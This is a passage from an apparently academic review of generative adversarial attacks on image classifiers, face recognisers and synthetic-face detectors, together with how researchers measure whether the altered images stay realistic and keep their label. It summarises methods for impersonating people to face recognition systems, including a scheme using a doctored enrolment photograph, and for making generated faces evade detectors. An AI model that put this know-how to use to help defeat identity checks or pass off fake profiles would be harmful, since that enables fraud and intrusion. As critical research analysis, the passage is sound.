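Denton and colleagues point out that $S$ may be large because the classifier responds to the attribute itself or because the edit changed something else that the classifier uses. For example, their makeup direction often altered hair as well. They checked the expressions by eye and left a larger test with human judges to later work.

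Face recognition gives a clearer measure of the damage ordinary edits do. In *Can GAN-induced Attribute Manipulations Impact Face Recognition?* (2022), Banerjee, Aggarwal and Ross edited 13 attributes in 2,641 photographs of 853 celebrities. They compared the edited photographs with originals using two face-recognition models, ArcFace and VGGFace. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that failed to match, at a threshold that lets 1% of pairs of different people match. The "male" edit works in both directions, adding makeup to men and facial hair to women.

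| Edit | AttGAN, ArcFace | STGAN, ArcFace | AttGAN, VGGFace | STGAN, VGGFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 25% | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| Glasses | 98% | 31% | 52% | 39% |
| Male | 47% | 30% | 43% | 42% |
| Brown hair | 34% | 19% | 31% | 26% |
| Pale skin | 40% | 18% | 34% | 27% |

Glasses added by AttGAN made ArcFace fail almost completely, while glasses added by STGAN, a later editing network, hardly affected it. The failure must therefore come largely from how AttGAN draws the glasses. All 13 AttGAN edits, even a change to brown hair, made ArcFace worse at recognizing faces, which suggests that the generator leaves traces that interfere with recognition whatever the attribute. The results do not include faces that AttGAN reconstructed without an edit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

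With STGAN, 11 of the 13 edits appeared to improve ArcFace. Some of the edited pairs may consist of a photograph and an edited version of it, which are easier to match than two separate photographs of the same person.

Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition*, tested how editing 26 facial attributes affects face recognition, using diffusion models instead of GANs. Their baseline method learns a person's appearance from ten photographs, then generates images of that person from a text prompt. The worst result on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs, came from giving people black hair. At a threshold that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, ArcFace failed to match 87% of these edited faces, compared with 10% of the original photographs.

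In the "no attribute" row, faces that the model drew without any edit already failed to match 24% of the time. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the failure rate was only 6% for black hair, against 5% without an edit. On CelebA, 14 of the 26 edits had a lower failure rate at the strict threshold than faces drawn without an edit.

Other edits impaired recognition even at a looser threshold of one in 1,000. Faces edited to look angry failed to match 20% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 24% on CelebA, and faces edited to look female failed 27% and 22% of the time. Unedited faces failed 5% of the time on both. Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion that editing can severely degrade recognition therefore holds for some attributes, though people might also fail to recognise some of these faces.

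Their own editing method matched much better, perhaps partly because its edits did not always appear. They used a vision-language model to check whether the requested attribute was visible, and its answer was yes for only 41% of black-hair edits and 25% of edits to make a face old. This check is unreliable, as the same model was correct for only 59.3% of a set of real photographs with known attributes.

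### The controls an attribute attack needs

Researchers can only credit a success to the attack after ruling out simpler causes on the same photographs. Reconstructing each photograph without an edit shows how much the generator alone changes the classifier's answers. Applying the same edits without optimisation, over a comparable number of attempts, shows the effect of changing the attribute alone. People must also confirm that the edited face still has its original label.

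| Study | Optimised attack | Unoptimised edits | Unedited reconstruction | Human check of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | yes | worst of ten random edits | no | no |
| Qiu and colleagues | yes | best of 17 edits | yes | no |
| Denton and colleagues | no | yes | not needed, faces were generated | inspection by the researchers |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | no | yes | not needed, faces were generated | yes |
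| Banerjee and colleagues (2022) | no | yes | no | no |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2024) | no | yes | yes | no |

In SemanticAdv's control, Qiu and colleagues counted the best of 17 ordinary edits, and still only 0.08% to 0.31% of the faces matched the chosen stranger at the looser threshold, and none did at the stricter ones. The version of the attack that optimises a single number had exactly the same rates, so the optimisation added nothing. These rates amount to one to four faces out of 1,280, about as many as would match by chance if one in 1,000 pairs of strangers did.

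An ordinary edit has almost no chance of making a face match one particular stranger, so this control was bound to give a low rate. That rate is little evidence about attacks meant only to avoid recognition, for which the ordinary edit is a much stronger baseline. If an attack used AttGAN to add glasses and stopped ArcFace from matching 98% of faces at the 1% threshold, the optimisation would have contributed nothing.

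## Attacks on face recognition and on detectors of synthetic faces

A face recogniser has to work for people who were not in its training data, so it can't choose from a fixed list of labels as an image classifier does. Instead, it compares embeddings, short vectors that should be similar for all photographs of one person. To fool it, an attacker has to move an embedding far enough in a useful direction.

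### Two goals and one threshold

Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of a photograph $x$, $D$ a measure of distance between embeddings, and $\tau$ the threshold, the largest distance that counts as a match. Verification, such as unlocking a phone, is a single comparison of this kind. Identification compares one photograph with a gallery of known people and returns the closest match. Lau, Liu and Chellappa (2023), in *Attribute-Guided Encryption with Facial Texture Masking*, write the two possible goals of an attack as

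$$D\big(f(\hat x),f(x)\big)\ge\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad D\big(f(\hat x),f(x_t)\big)\le\tau,$$

where $\hat x$ is the altered version of $x$ and $x_t$ shows another person. The first condition describes avoiding recognition, and the second describes impersonation.

Avoiding recognition is easier than impersonation because the embedding only has to move far enough in any direction, while impersonation requires it to land near one particular point. A stricter threshold (a smaller $\tau$) makes impersonation harder but avoidance easier, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the threshold. Researchers usually describe the threshold by its false accept rate, the share of image pairs showing different people that the system wrongly matches.

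### Adv-Attribute

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, attempt impersonation without access to the target model. They encode the attacker's photograph as a StyleGAN latent code $m$ and take existing attribute directions $z_i$ for a smile, glasses, a moustache, pale skin and blur. For each attribute, a small network adds an adjustment $n_i$, and the edited face is

$$\hat x = G\Big(m+\sum_i (z_i+n_i)\Big).$$

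Using $z_i$ alone would produce an ordinary attribute edit. The network computes $n_i$ from the difference between the attacker's face and the target's in a middle layer of a known recognition model, so the edit also increases the similarity that model computes between the two faces. One loss rewards similarity to the target person. A second penalises edits that are large or that stray from the attribute direction, and the method rebalances the two losses at every step.

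How much an attribute matters varies from face to face, so at each step the method estimates how much closer changing each attribute would bring the face to the target, and updates only the most useful one. Removing this selection lowered success rates by only 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

Jia and colleagues paired 100 attackers with 10 targets, trained their attack against two recognition models and tested it on a third. The table gives the share of impersonation attempts that succeeded on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, at a false accept rate of 1%. AdvFaces is an earlier one-pass generator that adds noise to faces.

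| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 19.3% | 21.8% | 2.6% |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| AdvFaces | 33.0% | 26.0% | 13.2% |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3% | 49.9% | 31.9% |

Results on a second collection, CelebA-HQ, were similar. SemanticAdv's figures were low even though it had succeeded almost every time with full access to the target model, at a threshold ten times stricter, so success with full access is a poor guide to transfer.

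A false accept rate of 1% is lenient enough that some faces may match without any attack. Lau and colleagues used the same nominal rate on CelebA-HQ and found that unaltered photographs matched the chosen stranger between 1.1% and 12.7% of the time, depending on the model. Jia and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a test with ordinary attribute edits, so the share of their success that comes from the learned adjustments is unknown.

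They also attacked two adversarially trained recognition models. Against one, 53% to 63% of attempts succeeded, more than against any of the ordinary models. They say this is because adversarial training prepares a model for pixel noise, not for edited attributes. But the fast gradient sign method also did much better against this model, with at least 20% success compared with at most 5% against the ordinary ones, and a looser threshold would explain both results.

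### Hiding one's own face

The same technique can protect people whose photographs a company collects without permission, in which case the "attacker" is the person in the photograph. *StyleAdv* (Le and Carlsson, 2024) presents a tool that takes a user's photograph and returns an edited version to post online.

The user can choose an edit, such as a beard or a new hair colour, and the tool then searches for a latent code that minimises

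$$\lambda_P L_P+\lambda_{SE}L_{SE}-\lambda_{ID}L_{ID}.$$

$L_P$ measures how different the photograph looks, and $L_{SE}$ measures the change in the latent code. The tool tries to increase $L_{ID}$, the distance between the old and new embeddings. It takes its gradients from a recognition model that it can inspect. If it can query the target model, it uses a few queries to determine when to stop. A second version, the residual attack, leaves the latent code unchanged and alters the fine detail that the generator failed to reconstruct.

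Le and Carlsson report that, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, latent edits defeated verification by five academic models 94.3% to 99.8% of the time, and the residual attack did so 95.3% to 100% of the time. In a gallery of 1,674 people, no model ranked the right person first. After the residual attack, the right person was among the 100 closest matches about 7% of the time, close to the 6% expected from a random ranking.

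Le and Carlsson's verification rates are too high because of how they count successes. Their test used 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of photographs of different people. The reported rates for the residual attack match their detailed counts only if every different-person pair counts as a success, though these pairs should not match even without an attack. FaceNet still matched 282 of the 3,000 same-person pairs, so the residual attack hid people from that model 90.6% of the time, not the reported 95.3%.

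Le and Carlsson found it much harder to impersonate another person than to hide the original identity. When they steered the edits towards another person, the edited faces hid the original identity 84% to 100% of the time on four models, but matched the other person far less often.

An intruder may need only one success, while a person who wants privacy needs every photograph to evade every recogniser. If each photograph has a 95% chance of escaping recognition and the failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 photographs will be recognised. The person also cannot change a copy that a company has already made, so the company can wait for a better model or train one on edited faces.

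Le and Carlsson tested such retraining by editing 70% of one person's training photographs, combining them with photographs of 529 other people, and retraining the recogniser. Its error rate on that person's unedited photographs fell from 99.7% to 35.9%, averaged over 20 people. The error rate with no edits was 6.6%, so retraining removed most, but not all, of the protection.

Many websites compress the photographs they receive, but Le and Carlsson report that compression barely changed the distance between the original and edited embeddings. However, the average distance for latent edits in that test was only about 0.30, below the thresholds of 0.36 to 0.43 that they list for their five models. If those thresholds apply, the typical edited photograph would still have matched the original.

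### What the user has to accept

The edits that protect people best also tend to change their appearance most. Of the edits Le and Carlsson tried with one tool, adding a beard or removing hair moved the embedding farthest, and changing the expression moved it least. When no chosen attribute guided the search, some faces no longer resembled the person. The residual attack preserves the person's appearance but sometimes leaves small artefacts.

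Friends should still recognise the edited face, so the tool offers no protection from a human investigator. Le and Carlsson accept this because software scans far more photographs than people could. An intruder, by contrast, must keep anyone who checks the photograph from noticing that something is wrong.

Lau and colleagues design their method for users who want to look good in the photographs they post. They reject methods that cover the face in noise or add odd patches, and note that make-up methods can work badly on men because the training data contain mostly women. Their method edits attributes such as age or a smile, then adds faint noise to the hair. On MobileFace, the attribute edits alone made 53.0% of faces match a chosen stranger, and adding noise to the hair raised this to 63.6%. Adding noise to all the textured parts of the image instead raised it to 78.0%, but the noise was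 easier to see.

Whether a protected photograph matches a stranger is a doubtful measure of privacy. A photograph that matches neither the stranger nor its owner counts as a failure, even though the owner is protected. A photograph can also match both people, which counts as a success even though the owner is still recognisable.

### One face with two identities

*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang et al., 2025) generates faces designed to match two people. In its scenario, an employee submits such a face as the enrolment photograph for a building's recognition system. An accomplice can then enter as the employee, while the employee can still use the system normally.

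A single embedding can match two strangers. Strangers' embeddings are often nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity around zero. A vector halfway between two perpendicular embeddings has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, well above the match thresholds of 0.16 to 0.42 used by the academic models in these experiments. The hard part is finding an image that has such an embedding and still looks like an ordinary photograph of one person.

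AdvFaceGAN is a one-pass generator that follows AdvGAN's scheme but trains against several recognition models at once. It takes photographs of two people and returns noise to add to one of the photographs. Its loss rewards similarity to both people. In one test, rewarding similarity to the person in the original photograph raised the average similarity to that person by 9.1 points and lowered the similarity to the other person by only 2.7.

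AdvFaceGAN changes no visible attribute, unlike the latent searches of Adv-Attribute and StyleAdv. It needs about 0.25 seconds per face and no retraining for a new pair of people. Training it took about five and a half days on a laptop, however, and it often fails when the two people differ in gender or skin tone.

### Detectors of synthetic faces

A detector of synthetic faces classifies images as real or generated. The true label depends on where the image came from, so people cannot determine it by looking. In a user study in *Evading Forensic Classifiers with Attribute-Conditioned Adversarial Faces* (Shamshad, Srivatsan and Nandakumar, 2023), participants labelled 81% of ordinary StyleGAN2 faces as real. However, an attack cannot change the true label. Searching a generator's latent space may turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, but any face it produces is still generated.

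In *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained two detectors on real faces and StyleGAN faces. The detectors were 97% and 93% accurate. When the researchers searched the latent space with full access to a detector, its accuracy on the resulting faces fell to 0%.

The same generator made both the faces that evaded the detectors and the faces that they caught. The detectors had therefore learned traces that most StyleGAN images contain but that the generator can avoid. Accuracy on randomly generated faces measures how well a detector works against people who don't try to evade it.

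It is less clear how well the faces fool a detector that the search did not use. Li and colleagues write that faces made against EfficientNet lowered Xception's accuracy from 93% to 50%, while faces made against Xception lowered EfficientNet's only from 97% to 90%, but their table gives the lowered accuracies as 5% and 9%. The higher figures are more likely to be right because Li and colleagues conclude that pixel attacks transfer better than theirs, which would not hold in both directions if the lower figures were correct.

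Shamshad and colleagues added control over the face's appearance, using a reference photograph or a written description. Against detectors to which they had full access, the attack succeeded 89% to 100% of the time. People labelled 72% of the faces made from reference photographs as real, a somewhat lower share than for ordinary generated faces. Someone could use this control to produce fake profiles that appear to belong to people of a particular age or ethnic group.

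The attack's success rate on unseen detectors ranged from 12% to 64%, even with a training method designed to improve transfer. The lowest figure, for a detector with 94% accuracy, may be only slightly higher than the share of unaltered synthetic faces that it misses. All of these detectors were trained on images from the same two sources, which should make transfer easier than against an unknown commercial detector.

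Newer detectors cover many more kinds of generated images, but researchers still find ways to evade them. *RAID* (2025) tested seven recent detectors on images from four text-to-image models. The images had been altered to fool a group of detectors at once, and they also evaded detectors the attackers had no access to, including commercial ones.

Other detectors need no training on labelled fakes. They check how well a generative model can reconstruct an image. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that attacks defeat these detectors too. Light compression helped the detectors slightly by disturbing the adversarial noise, but the harm from heavier compression outweighed this benefit.

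*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) argues that near-perfect laboratory results overstate how well detectors work on images that online platforms have resized and compressed, even without an attack. The paper's attack accounts for this processing and changes only bands of the image like those around a meme's caption. Under attack, detectors often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

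These recent attacks alter finished images instead of searching a GAN's latent space. They show that newer detectors remain vulnerable, but they do not show how well those detectors would withstand the latent-space searches of Li et al. or Shamshad et al.

### Commercial services

Neither Adv-Attribute nor StyleAdv reports a test on a commercial recogniser. Le and Carlsson mention that SemanticAdv had transferred to Microsoft's Azure face verification service and that LowKey, a privacy filter that adds noise, had considerably reduced the accuracy of Azure and Amazon Rekognition.

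Huang et al. compare attacks in more detail, testing the same ones on academic models and on three commercial services, Aliyun, Tencent and Face++. The table shows the range of impersonation rates across three unseen academic models and across the three services. Sibling-Attack is a gradient attack that also uses a model of facial attributes, and DiffAM applies make-up with a diffusion model.

| Attack | Academic models | Services, 0.1% false accepts | Services, 0.01% false accepts |
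|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFaceGAN | 84–99% | 88–95% | 77–90% |
| Sibling-Attack | 83–99% | 93–96% | 82–92% |
| Momentum attack | 80–98% | 67–78% | 37–67% |
| DiffAM | 38–66% | 4–32% | 0–14% |

Two of the attacks carried over to the services almost completely, while DiffAM nearly stopped working. The momentum attack did about as well as AdvFaceGAN on academic models but clearly worse on the services, so academic results do not reliably predict which attack will work in practice. The comparison somewhat favors AdvFaceGAN, which trained against eight known models, while the momentum attack used only one.

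The threshold also matters a great deal. Even the looser setting in the table accepts only 0.1% of strangers, compared with the 1% that Jia and colleagues used. Adv-Attribute would probably do worse at the stricter commercial settings, while a privacy tool such as StyleAdv would benefit.

AdvFaceGAN's main advantage is that its faces match both people more often. At the stricter setting, 58% to 68% of them matched both, compared with 17% to 52% for Sibling-Attack. On Face++, the momentum attack reached 65%, close to AdvFaceGAN's 68%.

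These rates come from comparing the generated face with the two photographs used to make it. A camera at a door takes a new photograph, with different light and a different pose. In Huang et al.'s example, a second photograph of the accomplice scored 70%, just above Aliyun's search threshold of about 68%. The success rate with new photographs could therefore be noticeably lower.

### Printed and worn attacks

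A deployed system also includes a camera, which digital attacks skip, and software that aligns and cleans the image before recognition. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, explain that faint changes across a whole image are hard to print and photograph accurately, and that an attacker can alter the face but not the background. Physical attacks therefore concentrate the change in something like a sticker, glasses, a hat or projected light.

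The survey covers 40 papers. It cites 26 studies for laboratory tests, in which researchers photograph people wearing the printed objects and pass the images to a model or online service, but only four for tests on complete systems, such as phone unlocking or a payment app. Evidence about real devices is therefore scarce even for attacks that researchers designed for physical use.

AdvFaceGAN partly avoids the problem because the altered image enters the system as a file and the accomplice shows an unaltered face to the camera. Huang et al. acknowledge that the attack works only digitally, and suggest taking enrolment photographs with a live camera. StyleAdv also needs no printing, since it is meant to protect photographs that people post online.

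Adv-Attribute would be much harder to use in person. Someone could put on glasses or grow a moustache, but the attack's learned adjustments also alter the rest of the face in ways that nobody can wear. Attacks designed to be worn are limited to changing a small area. In digital tests by Jia and colleagues, adversarial hats and glasses fooled unseen models in only 2.5% to 13.6% of attempts, before any loss from printing or photography.

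## How visible the changes are

Adversarial glasses are easy to see, but a passer-by may find nothing odd about them. Calling an attack "imperceptible" can mean that people cannot tell the image from the original, that the image does not look altered or artificial on its own, or that people still recognize what it was meant to show.

### Difference, realism and label

In a difference test, a person sees the adversarial image beside the original and tries to tell them apart. In a realism test, the person judges whether an image looks altered or artificial without seeing the original. In a label test, the person names what the image shows.

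An image can keep its correct label without looking realistic, and vice versa. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* gives the example of a digitally modified dog that people still recognise as an animal but find extremely unrealistic. A generator can also turn a 5 into a flawless 3 that is still labelled 5. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) therefore has people judge label and realism separately, and also counts the images for which they cannot decide whether the label still applies.

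*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example made from an existing image partly by how people judge it. They must give it the same label as the original and, on average, find it about as authentic as ordinary images from the same source. It may still look very different from the original.

| Attack | Beside the original | On its own | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
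| Bounded noise | hard to see if the budget is small | grainy if the budget is large | almost always kept |
| Universal noise | the same, but the pattern recurs in every image | may have a recognisable texture | almost always kept |
| Latent search | usually visible, because inversion already changes the photograph | at best as realistic as the generator's other images | at risk |
| Attribute edit | visible by design | unremarkable if the generator draws it well | depends on the attribute |

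Images made from scratch have no original, so only realism and label matter for them.

### What the measures compare

Pixel norms, SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with a reference, normally the original, so they indicate how different the two are. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images and indicates realism. None of these metrics measures whether people still see the right label.

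Pixel norms can rank changes in the wrong order, because they are large for some invisible changes, such as a one-pixel shift, and can be small for visible ones. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of 8.4 but leaves the digit readable. Erasing the top bar of a 7, perhaps 25 bright pixels, gives a distance of only 5 but leaves something like a 1.

SSIM compares small windows at the same position in two images. For windows $x$ and $y$ with mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

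$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. A multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on shrunken copies of both images. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) adds a pixel distance to MS-SSIM because MS-SSIM is less sensitive to colour. A recoloured face could therefore score well although anyone would see the change.

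A high SSIM does not guarantee that a changed image still belongs to its starting class. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) generated images with StyleGAN2 and mixed in the latent code of another class until a classifier changed its prediction. They kept only results with an SSIM of at least 0.95 and a small pixel distance from the starting image. Two assessors accepted 11 of 25 results as valid examples of the starting class for MNIST, 13 of 25 for CIFAR-10 and 23 of 25 for Fashion-MNIST.

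Part of the problem probably lies in the starting images, since staying close to a badly drawn digit does not make it recognisable. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation, which pulls a latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w).$$

A smaller $\psi$ gives more typical images with less variety. With $\psi=0.6$, the assessors accepted 20 of 25 MNIST images. The black background of these digits may also keep SSIM high, because two black windows score 1 however much the pen strokes change elsewhere in the image.

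LPIPS, short for "learned perceptual image patch similarity", compares the responses of a neural network to two images. If $\hat\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the network's response in layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\omega_l\odot\big(\hat\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\hat\phi_l(y)_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer $l$. The weights $\omega_l$ come from training on human judgements of which of two distorted images looks closer to the original.

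The same LPIPS value can mean different things for different kinds of images. Merabishvili and colleagues found that the average LPIPS distance between two valid images of the same class was 0.14 to 0.25 on MNIST and 0.34 to 0.42 on CIFAR-10. An attack that moves an MNIST digit by 0.2 therefore changes it about as much as replacing it with another drawing of the same digit, while on CIFAR-10 the same value is about half the distance between two separate pictures of the same class. LPIPS scores can also mislead if the attacked image is compared with something other than the original. Latent-HSJA's low scores came from comparing attacked faces with reconstructions instead of the actual photographs.

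FID passes real and generated images through the Inception classifier and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its internal features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. A low value means that the two collections have similar statistics, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of any single image. The generators in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) had very good FIDs of 0.91 for MNIST and 4.20 for house numbers. When a search used these generators to confuse a classifier, people recognised the original class in only 46% of cases for MNIST and 24% for house numbers. The FIDs measured the generators' ordinary output, whereas the search deliberately looked for unusual images.

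Fazlija and colleagues compared six attacks on ImageNet photographs and found that a Fréchet distance based on a newer network than Inception gave the best score to the images people found most obviously altered. Those images came from the recolouring attack NCF, which scored 147 (lower is better), while the other attacks scored between 548 and 1,865.

Sample size may explain part of this result. A Fréchet distance estimated from few images comes out too high. NCF fooled the classifier on about 2,700 photographs, while AdvPP, the attack with the worst score, fooled it on only about 240. If the comparison used only these successful images, NCF's larger sample gave it an advantage.

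Measures that score each image against its original did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, and even the best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

### AdvGAN in a two-second comparison

Xiao and colleagues tested how visible AdvGAN's noise was in the 100 photographs they had altered to fool Inception-v3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph and its altered version for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices, at most 20 each. They picked the altered version 49.4% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

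The budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The experiment did not compare AdvGAN with a pixel attack at the same budget, so it does not show that AdvGAN's discriminator made the noise harder to see. It is also weak evidence about the universal perturbations described earlier, most of which had a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, about four times as large.

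The reported margin of error, 1.96 percentage points, looks too small, because a 95% confidence interval for 500 independent choices would run from about 45% to 54%. As Fazlija and colleagues explain, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. To show that two kinds of image look equally real, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. AdvGAN's result would pass this test with a margin of five points either side of 50%, but not with a margin of three.

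Even a result of exactly 50% would not prove that people saw no difference, because a worker may notice that one photograph is slightly grainier and still not know which is more realistic. A test for visible differences would have workers judge whether two images are the same.

### Digits beside unrelated digits

Song and colleagues tested whether images from their latent search looked more natural than those from an equally effective pixel attack. They raised the perturbation budget of projected gradient descent until it fooled the two certified MNIST classifiers about as often as their own method did. Annotators then saw each adversarial digit next to a random digit from the dataset and tried to pick out the synthetic one.

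The digits from the latent search were identified 76.8% of the time for one classifier and 78.2% for the other. For projected gradient descent, the rates were 92.9% and 87.6%. The latent search therefore produced less conspicuous images at a similar success rate.

Those images were still far from undetectable, because guessing alone gives 50%. Suppose an annotator either spots the synthetic digit, with probability $s$, or guesses. The share of correct answers is then

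$$p=s+\tfrac12(1-s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=2p-1.$$

On this simple model, annotators spotted the digits from the latent search in 54% and 56% of pairs, compared with 86% and 75% for projected gradient descent.

The 76.8% and AdvGAN's 49.4% come from experiments that differ in almost every respect, so comparing them does not show that AdvGAN's changes are harder to see.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
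|---|---|---|
| Images | photographs, 299 by 299 pixels | handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels |
| Shown beside | the same photograph, unaltered | an unrelated real digit |
| Task | choose the more realistic image | identify the synthetic image |
| Target model | Inception-v3, undefended | classifiers with certified defences |
| Limit on pixel changes | 0.01 | none for the latent search |

Visibility depends especially on the target model, because an attacker must make larger changes to fool a robust classifier. Noise strong enough to fool a certified classifier, whether from AdvGAN or a pixel attack, would probably have been much easier to see than the noise Xiao and colleagues tested.

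Dunn and colleagues used another design, in which workers studied real examples and then picked from ten images the one they thought most likely to be generated. Guessing succeeds 10% of the time in that test, so its raw scores cannot be compared with those from tests that use pairs.

### Is the attack or the generator to blame?

Song and colleagues did not show annotators ordinary digits from the same GAN for comparison. Some of the adversarial digits may have looked synthetic because of the generator alone.

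*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) included this control. Its attack changes either the style inputs that control a StyleGAN image or the noise inputs that supply fine detail. People judged 74.7% of ordinary StyleGAN images to be real, compared with 74.3% after noise-based attacks and 70.8% after style-based ones. The attack therefore reduced realism only slightly, and most of the images that people rejected would probably have looked artificial without it.

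### Longer looks at single images

Brief comparisons can make an attack look better than it is. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested two attacks that do not use a GAN, one that recolours photographs and one that changes their texture. Workers saw each altered photograph beside its original for three seconds. They chose the recoloured version as the realistic one 47.6% of the time and the retextured version 43.3% of the time. The paper concludes that people have a hard time telling the altered photographs from the originals.

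For each attack, at least 10 workers judged each of 600 pairs. With at least 6,000 choices per attack, both results are too far below 50% to be due to chance. If workers either spotted the change or guessed, they spotted about 5% of the recoloured photographs and 13% of the retextured ones.

Fazlija and colleagues later tested the same recolouring attack with a different method. Their participants passed colour vision and comprehension checks, then rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs one at a time, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". The recoloured photographs averaged −1.67, while the real ones averaged 0.92. The participants worked at their own pace and had read about common kinds of image editing. The target model was also adversarially trained, which probably forced the attack to use stronger colours.

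The study tested six attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion models, with 346 participants. An attack counted as imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, and none qualified. AdvPP, a diffusion attack, had the best average rating, −0.52 compared with 0.59 for real photographs, but it fooled the classifier only 8% of the time. NCF fooled it 92% of the time and had the worst rating, −1.69.

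Subtle attacks also made people doubt real photographs. In most of the experiments, real photographs had an average rating between 0.9 and 1.0, but this average fell to 0.59 when they were shown alongside AdvPP's images. An attack's rating should therefore be compared with the rating of real images from the same session.

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged at least 88% of the altered images to be modified for four of the six attacks, but only 29% for AdvPP, the subtlest attack.

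Fazlija and colleagues did not test any GAN attacks, so their results do not directly measure how visible the changes made by latent search or attribute edits are. Little is known about this because, according to their review of earlier work, Joshi and colleagues did not assess image quality for their attribute attack, and the evaluation of Latent-HSJA relied entirely on automatic measures.

### Do people still see the right class?

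Software testers, like attackers, search latent spaces for images that expose faults in a classifier. They have studied more closely than attackers whether these images still show what they should, because the classifier is not at fault if they don't. An image is *valid* if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid image may still have the wrong label.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* reports human judgements of 694 GAN images that a classifier got wrong. Two people checked each image and found 454 valid, but only 202 of these still showed the intended class, so 71% of the apparent faults failed the check. The diffusion models in the same study did better, though 59% of their images failed. These failure rates are somewhat too high, since images seem to have been counted as invalid when the two people disagreed.

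The next table gives the share of images in which people did not see the intended class, either because they recognised nothing or saw something else. For *When and Why Test Generators*, it covers only the tool that used a GAN on all three datasets. For Merabishvili and colleagues, it covers the images made without truncation.

| Dataset | *When and Why Test Generators* | *Benchmarking Generative AI Models* | *Targeted Boundary Testing* | Merabishvili and colleagues |
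|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 47% | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | – | 58% | 8% |
| House numbers | 63% | 83% | 76% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 92% | 53% | 48% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 65% | 81% | – |

In each of the four studies, about half of the MNIST images failed, although the studies used different generators and search methods. Results for the other datasets are not this consistent. The 0% for ImageNet comes from only 20 images, all intended to show pizza. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* excludes images on which its two assessors disagreed, including about a quarter of the house-number images.

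The failures in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* are partly intentional, because its method, Mimicry, mixes the latent codes of two classes to find images on the border between them. Many of these images should therefore be ambiguous. On MNIST, people recognised the original digit 46% of the time and the other digit 42% of the time. On ImageNet, they recognised one of the two classes only 25% of the time, although they saw some class in 71% of cases. About 20 people judged ten images from each dataset, so the percentages are rough.

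Taking smaller steps through latent space did not raise the share of images that passed both checks. The benchmarking study ran each GAN search twice, with initial steps ten times larger the second time. For house numbers, 14% of images passed with small steps and 18% with large ones. For pizza, the shares were 41% and 44%. With both step sizes, the search continued until the classifier changed its answer, and by then people often labeled the image differently too.

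Automated validity checks miss many of these failures. In one ImageNet test from *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, two automated validators accepted all 20 images that a search produced with BigGAN. Human assessors agreed with each other on only 10 of the images and rejected four of those as showing no real object.

Failure rates can be much lower, however. For *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, three workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked StyleGAN images, and the majority agreed with the intended label 99.2% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% for style-based attacks and 99.7% for noise-based ones. The 12 classes were ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object, which are harder to confuse than a badly drawn 1 and a 7. Song and colleagues also had much lower failure rates than the testing studies, at 11% to 13% against the certified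 classifiers, despite their trouble with the digit 1.

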